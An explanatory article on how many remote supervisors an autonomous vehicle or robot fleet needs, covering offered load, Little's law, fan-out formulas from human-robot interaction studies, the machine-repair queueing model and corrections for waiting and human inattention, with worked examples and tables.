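# How many remote supervisors an autonomous fleet needs when requests for help come in clusters

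## What remote supervisors do and which quantities decide their number

A remote supervisor is a person who helps autonomous machines from a distance when they meet a situation they cannot, or are not allowed to, resolve alone. Operators of driverless taxis, trucks, drones and delivery robots employ such people. The machines get stuck only now and then, so one person can serve many of them, and the operator saves the cost of a driver in every vehicle. Deciding how many supervisors must be on duty is much like staffing a telephone help line. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, call the remote centre "essentially a call center for driverless cars".

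Most of the public evidence concerns robotaxis. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 supervisors on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for roughly every 43 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Another operator cannot simply copy this ratio, because it depends on how often Waymo's vehicles need help and how long each answer takes, and Waymo publishes neither figure in usable form.

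### From exception to release

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote supervision works. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that its trucks call for advice in situations such as an unusual road closure. It said that if no supervisor responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

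The robotaxi developer Motional described the sequence more fully in its reply to the senator. When the vehicle meets an exception, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops safely and sends a request with a picture of the situation and a proposed plan. A supervisor approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked lane. The vehicle checks the suggestion against its surroundings and drives on if it can do so safely. If remote help fails, the vehicle stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

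The workload from a request is the time a supervisor spends on it. The vehicle's delay is longer, since it runs from when the vehicle stops until it moves again and includes any wait for a free supervisor. That wait is not counted as workload because it results from how many supervisors are on duty.

Waymo's vehicles keep driving, where they can, while a request is open, and Waymo told the senator that they resolve a "vast majority" of requests before a supervisor answers. A raw count of requests would therefore overstate supervisors' work, but by less than the full share of self-resolved requests, because a supervisor may already have opened a request and started to study the scene. Averaging handling time over all requests, with zero for those no supervisor opened, accounts for both effects.

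After answering a request, a Waymo supervisor returns to a common pool and takes the next one from any vehicle. However, Waymo's software matches each request only with someone certified for that type, and a separate team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police. A calculation that treats all supervisors as interchangeable will somewhat underestimate how many such a centre needs, because a free supervisor without the right certification cannot help a waiting vehicle.

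### Remote assistance and remote driving

Supervisors help in two ways, which take very different amounts of time. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' January 2026 draft rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), distinguish them by who does the driving. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, including braking and steering.

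Most of the seven companies told Markey that their supervisors only assist. Tesla, the exception, said its supervisors can control a car directly, but only after every other measure has failed and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a supervisor prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but says that nobody has used it outside training.

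Assistance can be quick because, as Daw and colleagues point out, a person who picks or draws a path for the vehicle can finish before the vehicle has driven it. Waymo puts the average time between a request and the arrival of advice at "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the supervisor's review. A remote driver has to stay for the whole manoeuvre. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, driving 200 metres takes about 45 seconds, on top of the time needed to understand the scene and take control.

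A small share of long requests can take more of supervisors' time than a large share of short ones. Suppose 95% of requests need 20 seconds of advice and 5% need ten minutes of remote driving. The mean is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 600 = 49 seconds per request. Remote driving accounts for 30 of those seconds, so an operator who timed only the short requests would plan for less than half of the work.

### The quantities in words and symbols

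The request rate, λ, is the number of requests that reach the centre per unit of time. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, calculates it as λ = r × n, where r is the request rate per vehicle and n is the number of vehicles on the road, excluding parked ones. The request rate also varies with the time of day, so planners calculate it separately for each period, especially the busiest.

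Handling time, h, is how long one request occupies a supervisor. Robotics researchers call it interaction time. Queueing texts often use its inverse, the service rate μ = 1/h, which is the number of requests one uninterrupted supervisor could finish per unit of time.

Multiplying the request rate λ by the mean handling time h gives the offered load, a = λ × h = λ/μ. This is the average number of supervisors who would be busy if every request reached a free supervisor immediately. It is dimensionless, but telephone engineers express it in erlangs, named after Agner Krarup Erlang, whose formulas give the probability of waiting when a centre pools its staff.

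With m supervisors on duty, utilisation is ρ = a/m, the share of their time spent on requests. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors this figure in real time. When it gets too high, Zoox brings in more supervisors, moves sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available, according to its reply to Markey. The last measure reduces n and therefore the load.

The delay probability, P, is the chance that a request finds all m supervisors busy. It measures what the vehicle and its passengers notice, and unlike the load it depends on the pattern in which requests arrive. The usual starting assumption is Poisson arrivals: requests occur independently, so that one vehicle's call makes another's neither more nor less likely. If the average rate is λ, the probability of exactly k requests in a period of length t is

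P(k) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

and the variance of the count equals its mean, λt.

All of this concerns how many supervisors are on duty at one moment, but a fleet needs more than that on its staff. Goodall, for instance, adds the numbers for a day shift and a night shift, then doubles the sum because staff on twelve-hour shifts work four days and rest four.

### Why the load is rate times handling time

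The product λ × h is a case of Little's law, which equates the average number of items in a system with the rate at which they enter multiplied by the average time each one stays. Here the system is the set of requests that supervisors are handling.

If a small centre receives six requests in an hour, with handling times of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 minutes, they take up 15 minutes of supervisors' time. On average, 15/60 = 0.25 supervisors are busy during that hour. Multiplying the request rate (6/60 = 0.1 requests a minute) by the mean handling time (15/6 = 2.5 minutes) also gives 0.25.

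The agreement is no accident. For N requests in T minutes with handling times h₁ to h_N,

average number busy = (h₁ + … + h_N)/T = (N/T) × (h₁ + … + h_N)/N = λ × h.

The middle step only multiplies and divides by N. A request that straddles the start or end of the period causes a small error, which shrinks as the period lengthens. The centre must keep up with incoming requests, or some will never enter the sum.

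This derivation doesn't use the clock times of the requests. If the six requests come ten minutes apart, one supervisor handles them all and no vehicle waits. If all six come at nine o'clock, the centre needs six supervisors to avoid any wait. With only one, the last vehicle waits 11 minutes even if the supervisor takes the shortest requests first. The load is 0.25 in both cases, so Little's law is safe to use on clustered requests but can't be used to detect clustering.

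The law also applies to the queue. If 25 requests arrive each minute and wait half a minute on average, then an average of 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 vehicles are waiting at any moment, in addition to those already receiving help.

### A fleet of 1,500 vehicles

If a fleet has 1,500 vehicles on the road and each makes one request an hour, the centre receives 1,500 requests an hour, or 25 a minute. If each request takes two minutes, the offered load is 25 × 2 = 50.

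| Quantity | Symbol | Value for the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on the road | n | 1,500 |
| Requests per vehicle | r | 1 an hour |
| Request rate | λ = r × n | 25 a minute |
| Mean handling time | h = 1/μ | 2 minutes |
| Offered load | a = λ × h | 50 |
| Supervisors on duty | m | the unknown |
| Utilisation | ρ = a/m | 83% if m = 60 |
| Delay probability | P | depends on m and on the arrival pattern |

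The first rows are calculated as if all 1,500 vehicles could request help at any moment. The true number is slightly lower, because a vehicle that is already receiving help will not send a second request. With about 50 vehicles being helped at once, the error is about 3%, which is small enough to ignore in normal operation.

The request rate and the handling time are necessarily assumptions. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their supervisors intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and added that requests per mile have fallen as its software improved.

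Goodall faced the same gap and used disengagements instead, which are occasions when a test vehicle's automation failed or its safety driver took over. At Waymo's 2018 rate of one per 397 hours, the 1,500 vehicles would send fewer than four requests an hour. Even at ten minutes each, the longest handling time Goodall assumed, the load would be about 0.6. This is almost certainly far too low for present-day remote assistance, because disengagements leave out requests for which a safety driver would not have taken over. Waymo's supervisors also check whether a cabin is clean or empty, for example, and its vehicles sometimes seek confirmation when they could have gone ahead without it.

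California's newer data will not answer the question either, because they exclude stops that a supervisor ends with advice. The state dropped disengagement reports in April 2026 and now requires reports of "vehicle immobilization", according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That term covers a driverless vehicle stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely.

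Waymo's totals allow a rough check of the example fleet's workload, which is 2 minutes of attention an hour per moving vehicle. Waymo's 70 supervisors can give at most 4,200 minutes of attention an hour. Its fleet covers over four million miles a week, or about 38,000 kilometres in an average hour. That takes about 1,700 moving vehicles at 22 km/h, which Goodall gives as the typical speed on San Francisco's main streets, or about 850 at the US average of 45 km/h. If the supervisors never paused, they could give each moving vehicle between 2.5 and 5 minutes an hour. Real supervisors do pause, so the example's 2 minutes is probably on the heavy side, but it is not absurd.

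Readers with better figures can substitute them. A handling time of one minute halves the load to 25, and a handling time of five minutes raises it to 125. Twelve requests an hour at ten seconds each would again give a load of 50.

### Fifty is only an average

Fifty supervisors would be exactly enough if a request arrived every 2.4 seconds and each took exactly two minutes. Real requests arrive at irregular intervals and take varying amounts of time. When few arrive, some supervisors sit idle, and that idle time can't be used later when many arrive. With utilisation at 100%, there is no spare capacity to clear a backlog, so it tends to grow over the shift. The centre therefore needs more than 50 supervisors.

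If the vehicles act independently, the number of requests per minute varies modestly. Each of the 1,500 vehicles has a one-in-sixty chance of calling in a given minute, so the number of requests has a mean of 25 and a variance of 1,500 × 1/60 × 59/60 = 24.6, close to the Poisson variance of 25. The standard deviation is about 5, and about 96% of minutes have between 15 and 35 requests. Goodall, who assumes Poisson arrivals for a fleet of millions, notes that such arrivals make demand "fairly uniform".

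But vehicles in one fleet share streets, software and networks. A power cut can darken the traffic lights for every vehicle in a district at once. After the San Francisco outage of December 2025, Waymo described a "concentrated spike" in requests, according to the Cyprus Mail. Software faults can affect even more vehicles because every car runs the same code. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that when Waymo recalled its vehicles over two driving faults in November 2026, the recall covered all 4,488 of them. Several of the companies that answered Markey design their vehicles to pull over or stop when they lose their network connection. A regional outage could therefore halt many vehicles together while no supervisor can reach them, and their requests would all arrive when the connection returns.

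Such events may be rare enough to leave the long-run average at 25 requests a minute and the load at 50. Even so, keeping waits short could require a very different number of supervisors than it would if requests were independent.

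## Estimating how many machines one person can supervise

In the early 2000s, robotics researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah asked how many search robots one person could direct at once, a number they called fan-out. They estimated it from two measurements: how long a robot works acceptably without attention (neglect time, NT) and how long a person takes to get it working well again (interaction time, IT). Dividing NT by IT gives the number of other robots the person can look after while one works unattended.

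The method is more than twenty years old, but researchers still use it. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for supervising drones, describes fan-out as a metric for estimating how many drones one person can control.

### Serving machines in turn

Suppose a robot runs for six minutes after each instruction, and giving an instruction takes two minutes. Once the operator has finished with the first robot, she has six minutes before it needs her again. In that time she can instruct a second, a third and a fourth. She can therefore supervise four robots: the three that fit into the neglect time, plus the one she started with. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reason in the same way to the general formula:

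fan-out = NT/IT + 1

One round of n robots takes n × IT, and each robot needs attention again NT + IT after its last interaction began. The operator gets back in time only if n × IT ≤ NT + IT, which simplifies to n ≤ NT/IT + 1. With a fifth robot, a round would take ten minutes, but each robot would need attention again after eight, so every robot would stand idle for two minutes per round.

The formula applies to identical, independent robots. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if none can do another's job and none affects how well another performs. Robots that meet this definition can still make requests for help that are not independent. For example, two robotaxis carrying different passengers meet the definition even if a single power cut stops both.

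### Attention demand and activity time

An earlier paper by two members of the group, Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, starts from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. They call it robot attention demand:

RAD = IT/(IT + NT)

A machine that needs interaction time IT and then runs unattended for neglect time NT occupies its supervisor for IT/(IT + NT) of the time. In the example, IT is 2 and NT is 6, so this share is 2/8, or a quarter. Fan-out, the estimated number of machines one person can supervise, is the reciprocal of that share, which is four. The formula NT/IT + 1 gives the same result, since (IT + NT)/IT = NT/IT + 1.

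Shares are convenient for mixed fleets because they can be added together. *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) allows any combination of robots whose attention demands sum to no more than 1. If a robotaxi needs two minutes of attention in every 60 and a delivery robot needs two in every 20, one supervisor could in principle handle 15 taxis and 5 delivery robots, because 15 × 2/60 + 5 × 2/20 = 1.

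The third version comes from Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, who divide activity time by interaction time:

fan-out = AT/IT

Activity time (AT) is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command. It differs from neglect time (NT) because a robot may also be working while its operator attends to it. If O is the fraction of the interaction time (IT) during which the robot is active, then AT = O × IT + NT. Substituting this into the formula AT/IT gives NT/IT + O.

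A car keeps moving while its driver steers, so O is 1, and its fan-out is barely above 1 because nobody can neglect a car for long. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so O is 0, but it may then run for months. The activity-time formula matches the other two when O is 1 and gives one machine fewer when O is 0, because it leaves out the machine that stands still during its interaction. In the example, if each robot stops while the operator instructs it, she supervises four robots but only three are running at any moment.

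### Measuring neglect time

Neglect time depends on how much deterioration the operator will accept. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot's effectiveness as a curve that falls from the moment its user looks elsewhere. Neglect time is how long the curve takes to fall to a chosen minimum. *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2003), for example, sets the minimum at half of peak performance. With a lower minimum, the same robot has a longer neglect time and a higher fan-out, but its average performance is worse.

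Fleet operators face the same choice when they decide how soon a vehicle should ask for help. Cars that try for a minute to get past a parked van before calling will have longer neglect times than cars that call at once. This raises the estimated fan-out, but the passengers and the traffic behind may be worse off.

Difficult surroundings shorten neglect time. When Olsen and Wood cut obstacle density in a simulated maze from 35% to 22%, the activity time of their most capable robots rose by about two-thirds. Fan-out estimated from quiet suburban streets would therefore be too high for the same vehicles downtown.

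The group first measured neglect time by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing it until it stopped making progress. The results were consistently too long, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and set it short, easy goals when they didn't trust it. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which they could record in actual use. They measured it from a command until the robot stopped making progress or received another command.

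Crandall and colleagues still used the concept of neglect time, but they forced people to leave their robots unattended. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes in 120 ten-minute sessions. Whenever a student finished with one robot, the computer blocked access to it for 5 to 60 seconds. During that time, the student guided a second robot or did two-digit sums. The researchers measured performance as how fast the robot approached its goal, relative to the fastest possible speed.

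After 30 seconds without attention, simulated robots that followed a series of waypoints still performed at about 40% of capacity. Robots steered by joystick and robots that knew only what to do at the next intersection had dropped to zero or close to it. Eight more students then drove a real robot through a condemned building and played Tetris while it ran unattended. The waypoint method again tolerated neglect better, but the next-intersection method reached higher peak performance, largely because the real robot couldn't locate itself precisely enough to follow waypoints well. Neglect times measured in simulation therefore need to be checked on real machines.

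The operator of a working fleet can skip these methods and calculate neglect time from its logs, by averaging the time between the end of one request and the start of the same vehicle's next request.

### Measuring interaction time

Interaction time is harder to observe because much of it is thinking. Olsen and Goodrich split it into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan through the controls. Only the last shows up clearly in mouse clicks and keystrokes, and Olsen and Goodrich say it is rarely the largest part.

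In a remote centre, software usually selects the vehicle by sending each request to a free supervisor. The supervisor must still work out what is happening around an unfamiliar vehicle. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that automatic selection may lengthen this step, because the supervisor doesn't know why the vehicle was selected. The vehicle's performance may keep falling during this delay, which Crandall and colleagues call a switching cost and include in interaction time. The delay may also vary with the surroundings. *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2004) analyses the time operators needed to understand a vehicle's situation in arid and in wooded terrain.

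In an experiment, remote drivers absorbed in a reading task took 5.3 seconds longer on average to react, according to Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024). Reading is only a rough stand-in for attending to another vehicle, but if each request in the example fleet took 5.3 seconds longer than the assumed two minutes, the load would rise from 50 to about 52. For requests that take only 20 seconds, the same delay would increase the load by more than a quarter.

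Olsen and Goodrich could not time thought directly, so they proposed calculating interaction time from quantities they could observe. One way is to count how many robots a person keeps running and solve the fan-out formula for IT. Another is to give the person a second job, such as mental arithmetic, and use the results to estimate FT, the fraction of time the robot leaves the person free. Then IT = NT × (1 − FT)/FT. A robot that runs unattended for six minutes and leaves its operator free 75% of the time would need 6 × 0.25/0.75 = 2 minutes per interaction.

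In practice the score on the second job measures free time only indirectly, so Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", a unitless quantity that is good enough for comparing sets of controls. Staffing decisions need a measure in minutes. To get one, a centre should time each request from when the supervisor opens it until that person is ready for another. A log that covers only the time spent entering commands would miss most of the work.

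### Testing the formula

Olsen and Wood tested the formula without knowing interaction time. If fan-out equals AT/IT, then activity time divided by fan-out should be the same for all robots with the same controls, however capable the robots are. They simulated a simple robot that stopped at the first obstacle, a bouncing robot that rebounded and tried to keep getting closer to its goal, and a planning robot that detected nearby obstacles and worked out a path around them.

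Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find ten targets in a maze. They offered cash prizes to the fastest because paid volunteers in earlier trials had often not tried very hard. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and Olsen and Wood took the average number in motion as the fan-out.

| Robot | Obstacle density | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
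| Simple | 35% | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

Interaction effort stayed near 3 although activity time varied more than fivefold. (Dividing the averages in the table gives slightly different values, presumably because Olsen and Wood divided trial by trial.) They found no statistically significant difference between the three kinds of robot at either density. This supports the formula, although with eight people per race the study could have missed a moderate difference.

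Two further races showed where the estimate fails. A smaller display, which made people scroll around the maze, raised effort by about 25% for the bouncing and planning robots but by 46% for the simple ones. Fan-out for the simple robots was only 1.12 on that display, so people were steering one robot almost continuously rather than supervising several.

The other race varied the robots' speed. When the bouncing robots slowed to a fifth of their top speed, fan-out nearly tripled, from 1.62 to 4.44, but effort per interaction also rose by almost 40%, from 2.53 to 3.51. Olsen and Wood attribute the extra effort to monitoring the robots and switching between them. An interaction time measured with one or two machines is therefore likely to be too short for someone who supervises many, and the resulting fan-out too high.

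Crandall and colleagues tested whether measurements on single robots could predict how a team performs. They measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people, and predicted how long one person with three robots would need to collect nine goals. Another 24 people then did the task. Each robot used either the next-intersection method or a more autonomous one, where the user marked a region and the robot found its own way there. The researchers tested all four possible mixes of the two methods among the three robots, in mazes of three levels of difficulty.

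Predicted and observed times agreed closely in the easiest mazes, though the researchers note that the data were not statistically significant. In the harder mazes, teams made up mostly of the less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators had stopped serving every robot in turn and instead parked robots in different regions, waited for a goal to appear near one, and ignored the rest. This worked because any robot could collect any goal, contrary to the independence assumption. The predictions still ranked the combinations almost correctly.

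The experiment supports using single-robot measurements to compare designs. It is weaker evidence for how many supervisors a fleet needs, because the teams had only three robots. Robotaxi supervisors also can't neglect one stranded car in favor of another that is closer to its destination.

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested fan-out estimates in an experiment where twelve people sent two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to retrieve objects before the maze blew up. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, while losses of robots rose between four and six, so the true fan-out was between four and six. The formula NT/IT + 1 gave an answer in that range when the researchers used times from the six- and eight-robot sessions, but its answer was too low with times from the smaller teams.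 Activity-based estimates had the same fault.

The cause was neglect time, since interaction time hardly changed with team size. People with only two robots had time to spare and kept correcting them, so they left each robot alone for shorter periods than people with eight did. A company that pilots its service with two vehicles per supervisor could make the same mistake and conclude that its vehicles need more attention than they do. The risk is smaller if supervisors step in only when a vehicle requests help.

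### From fan-out to a headcount

Each vehicle in the example fleet sends one request an hour, and each request takes two minutes. A vehicle therefore runs for 58 minutes between one interaction and the next, so

fan-out = 58/2 + 1 = 30.

At 30 vehicles per supervisor, a fleet of 1,500 needs 1,500/30 = 50 supervisors. The offered load was also 50, and the two figures always agree. Each vehicle sends one request per cycle of length NT + IT, so n vehicles send λ = n/(NT + IT) requests per unit of time. Multiplying by the handling time, which is the same as IT, gives

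a = λ × IT = n × IT/(NT + IT) = n/fan-out.

Dividing fleet size by fan-out is therefore just another way to calculate the offered load, with no allowance for waiting or variation. If the number of supervisors, m, equals the offered load, a, utilisation is 100%.

The match is exact only if the neglect time is 58 minutes, because the hour between requests includes the two minutes of help. If the vehicles ran for a full 60 minutes after each interaction, fan-out would be 31 and the load would be 48.4, about 3% lower.

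*Reverse to Advance* (2026) explicitly uses the same ratio to measure utilisation. It estimates how busy one person would be with several learning robots by multiplying the number of robots by intervention time and dividing by running time. In one test-tube handling task, a robot needed 42 seconds of intervention in 1,365 seconds of running. Ten such robots would occupy a person for 31% of the time, and about 32 would take up all of it. The paper warns that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

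With 30 vehicles, the supervisor has 60 minutes of work in every hour. That is feasible only if each vehicle calls just as the previous one drives off. If vehicles call at random times, requests will often overlap. If help always arrived immediately, each of the other 29 vehicles would be receiving help one-thirtieth of the time, and the chance that none of them is being helped when a given vehicle calls would be (29/30)^29, or about 37%. Nearly two in three requests would therefore start while at least one other was still open, and a lone supervisor would have to keep those vehicles waiting.

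For this reason *Teams*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, calls fan-out an upper bound and "only a designer guideline". Sharing the work among 50 supervisors helps, because a vehicle waits only when all 50 are busy. At 100% utilisation, however, the queue would still tend to grow.

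## Correcting the estimate for waiting and for human limits

The machine-repair model shows how long machines wait for a single supervisor when they call at random times. It is named after a factory repairer who looks after a fixed number of machines. Mathematicians also call it a finite-source queue, because a machine that has stopped can't send another request.

### One supervisor and N machines

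Suppose each of N machines runs for the neglect time NT on average, then stops and requests help. One supervisor answers the requests one at a time, and each takes the interaction time IT on average. The state of the system is n, the number of stopped machines, which ranges from 0 to N and includes the one receiving help.

The usual version assumes that both times are exponentially distributed. The chance that a running machine stops in the next minute then doesn't depend on how long it has been running, and the same is true of an interaction ending. When n machines are stopped, the other N − n are running, so the state rises by one at the rate (N − n)/NT. While at least one machine is stopped, the state falls by one at the rate 1/IT.

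In the long run, the system must step up from n to n + 1 as often as it steps back down. If P_n is the share of time with n machines stopped,

P_n × (N − n)/NT = P_(n+1)/IT.

Starting from n = 0 and applying this repeatedly gives

P_n = P_0 × N!/(N − n)! × (IT/NT)^n

The shares must add up to 1, which determines P_0. The supervisor is idle only when no machine is stopped, so utilisation is ρ = 1 − P_0.

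The mean wait, W, comes from counting requests in two ways. The supervisor completes ρ/IT requests per unit of time. Each machine sends one request per cycle of running, waiting and receiving help, so N machines send N/(NT + W + IT). The two rates must be equal, which gives

W = N × IT/ρ − NT − IT.

For 20 machines with a neglect time of 19 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute, simple fan-out is 19/1 + 1 = 20, so one person should just manage, with one machine stopped at any time. The queueing model gives P_0 = 0.134, so utilisation is 87% and the mean wait is 20/0.866 − 20 = 3.1 minutes. With the 1-minute interaction, each request stops a machine for an average of 4.1 minutes. Requests arrive at 0.866 a minute, so by Little's law the average number of stopped machines is 0.866 × 4.1, or about 3.5.

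The supervisor has no work 13% of the time, yet six or more machines are stopped 23% of the time. About 84% of requests have to wait.

| Machines | Utilisation | Mean wait | Machines stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0.2 min | 0.3 |
| 10 | 48% | 0.7 min | 0.8 |
| 15 | 70% | 1.5 min | 1.8 |
| 20 | 87% | 3.1 min | 3.5 |
| 25 | 96% | 5.9 min | 6.7 |

A spreadsheet can produce this table without factorials. When a machine stops, the average number of others already stopped is the same as the average number stopped in a fleet with one machine fewer. Each of those takes IT on average, including the one already receiving help, because an exponential interaction has the same expected time left however long it has lasted. The mean wait, W, with 20 machines is therefore IT times the average number stopped with 19. The average number stopped in a fleet of N machines is N × (W + IT)/(NT + W + IT).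 The calculation starts with a single machine, which never waits, and adds one machine at a time.

Less variable times would shorten these waits, and a perfectly regular timetable would remove them.

### The example fleet with one supervisor per group

In the example fleet, a vehicle runs for 58 minutes between two-minute interactions, and simple fan-out gave 30 vehicles per supervisor. If each supervisor serves only her own group, the repair model gives a mean wait of 7.8 minutes. About 87% of requests wait, compared with the earlier estimate of two in three. The earlier figure was lower because it was based on the assumption that help always arrived immediately, so it left out vehicles already in the queue.

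| Vehicles per supervisor | Supervisors for 1,500 vehicles | Utilisation | Mean wait | Vehicles stopped in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 88% | 7.8 min | 217 |
| 22 | 69 | 69% | 3.3 min | 126 |
| 15 | 100 | 49% | 1.5 min | 86 |
| 11 | 137 | 36% | 0.9 min | 72 |

Even with no waiting, about 50 vehicles would be stopped while receiving help. Getting the mean wait below a minute takes 137 supervisors, who would be idle almost two-thirds of the time. So many are needed mostly because the fleet is divided into separate groups, where one supervisor may be idle while another has a queue. Pooling the supervisors greatly reduces the number needed.

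The first row also shows why a badly understaffed centre can look less overloaded than it is. Vehicles waiting in the queue for help send no new requests, so each vehicle calls every 68 minutes instead of every 60, and the measured load is 44 instead of 50. An operator who calculates the load from a period of long waits should divide the number of requests by the time vehicles spent running, rather than by their total time on the road.

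### Waits that people cause

The supervisor in the repair model notices every request immediately and never tires, so adding machines can't reduce the number that are working. With a 19-minute neglect time, that number rises from 16.5 with 20 machines to 18.3 with 25 and levels off at 19. Real teams can do worse. In *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) drew on a literature search to model a person supervising several vehicles. In their model, adding vehicles brings diminishing gains at first and eventually lowers overall productivity.

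Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tried to put human limits into the fan-out formula. (UAVs are uninhabited aerial vehicles, or drones.) They added a wait time, WT, to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

WT includes the time a drone waits in the queue while the person deals with other drones. It also includes time lost because the person hasn't noticed that a drone needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this second delay to a loss of situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next.

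They measured both in a simulated military mission. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four drones that had to reach targets at set times. The drones flew themselves, but their supervisors had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. Each person did one 30-minute session with seven such events and another with 13.

Three people used each of four displays. One was a table of times, and another was a graphical timeline. A third, "active" display added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them. The fourth, and most automated, display armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

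Unnoticed problems caused by far the most waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue and 82 seconds for the interaction itself. Typically, a person forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threatened area. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits from the busier session, estimated capacity fell by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others. With only three people per display, the difference between displays is much less certain than the finding that waiting greatly reduces estimated capacity.

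Many of those lost minutes would not occur at a robotaxi centre, because a robotaxi requests help, whereas the simulated drones often left their supervisor to discover the problem. Time would still be lost when a robotaxi fails to detect a problem.

The formula can also be written as (NT + IT + WT)/(IT + WT), the reciprocal of the share of time that one machine spends waiting or receiving help. It therefore gives the number of machines at which an average of one is waiting or receiving help. That may be a sensible target for service, but it isn't the most machines a person can handle.

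WT also depends on how many machines the supervisor had when it was measured. In the 20-machine case, the mean wait is 3.1 minutes, and the formula gives 19/4.1 + 1, or fewer than six machines. With six machines, waits would average about 18 seconds, and the formula would give more than 15. The formula's result matches the fleet size used to measure the wait at about 11 machines, where the supervisor is busy a little over half the time. An operator using the formula should therefore measure waits at the fleet size it is considering, or calculate them from a queueing model.

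### Comparing the formulas with observed waits

These estimates can be tested against the maze experiment, which used teams of two to eight robots and found that performance was best with four to six. *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) reports the average interaction, neglect and wait times for each team size. The table adds the waits that the repair model gives for the same interaction and neglect times, the two fan-out estimates, and the share of time the person was busy.

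| Robots | IT | NT | Observed wait | Wait from repair model | NT/IT + 1 | NT/(IT + WT) + 1 | Person busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 s | 22.3 s | 8.7 s | 8.2 s | 2.2 | 1.8 | 74% |
| 4 | 16.9 s | 36.6 s | 26.9 s | 22.6 s | 3.2 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 6 | 15.8 s | 44.7 s | 45.0 s | 38.7 s | 3.8 | 1.7 | 90% |
| 8 | 15.7 s | 52.2 s | 67.6 s | 59.7 s | 4.3 | 1.6 | 93% |

(These estimates use the rounded averages of all sessions. Those that Crandall and Cummings report can differ a little, such as 2.45 for the simple formula with two robots.)

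The repair model underestimates the observed waits by 6% to 16%, which is a good result for a model that doesn't account for the mazes. The agreement at eight robots is partly arithmetic, because when a person is almost always busy, the length of a cycle is close to the number of robots times the interaction time. The comparison for two and four robots is therefore more informative. The underestimate could be due to time in which the person did not notice that a robot had reached its goal, since the observed waits include such lapses.

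The corrected fan-out formula gives steady estimates across team sizes, which Crandall and Cummings count in its favour. But its estimates were below two robots, when people did best with four to six. Cummings and Mitchell had presented their formula as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction, yet the best team sizes in this experiment exceeded that limit.

Crandall and Cummings suspected that an older performance-based prediction was too low because it relied on averages. They simulated the task 10,000 times for each team size, using whole distributions of robot performance and models of how people chose between robots. The simulation predicted the number of objects collected fairly well, but slightly too low. Its predictions were worst when they used data from two-robot teams to predict the results of much larger teams, because people behaved differently when they had more robots.

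### When the person misjudges the robot

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) model that change in behaviour in *Fan-Out Revisited*. They argue that neglect time conflates how long a robot can manage alone with how long its supervisor thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out. The more the supervisor's estimate differs from the robot's real ability, the further actual fan-out falls below that bound.

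Suppose a robot can work alone for 19 minutes and each interaction takes one minute. The upper bound is then 20 robots per supervisor. A supervisor who doesn't trust the robot and checks it after nine minutes spends one minute in every ten on it, so she can serve only ten. A supervisor who expects it to last 29 minutes may be assigned more robots, but each stands idle for ten minutes before she returns to it, so the number assigned overstates the number working.

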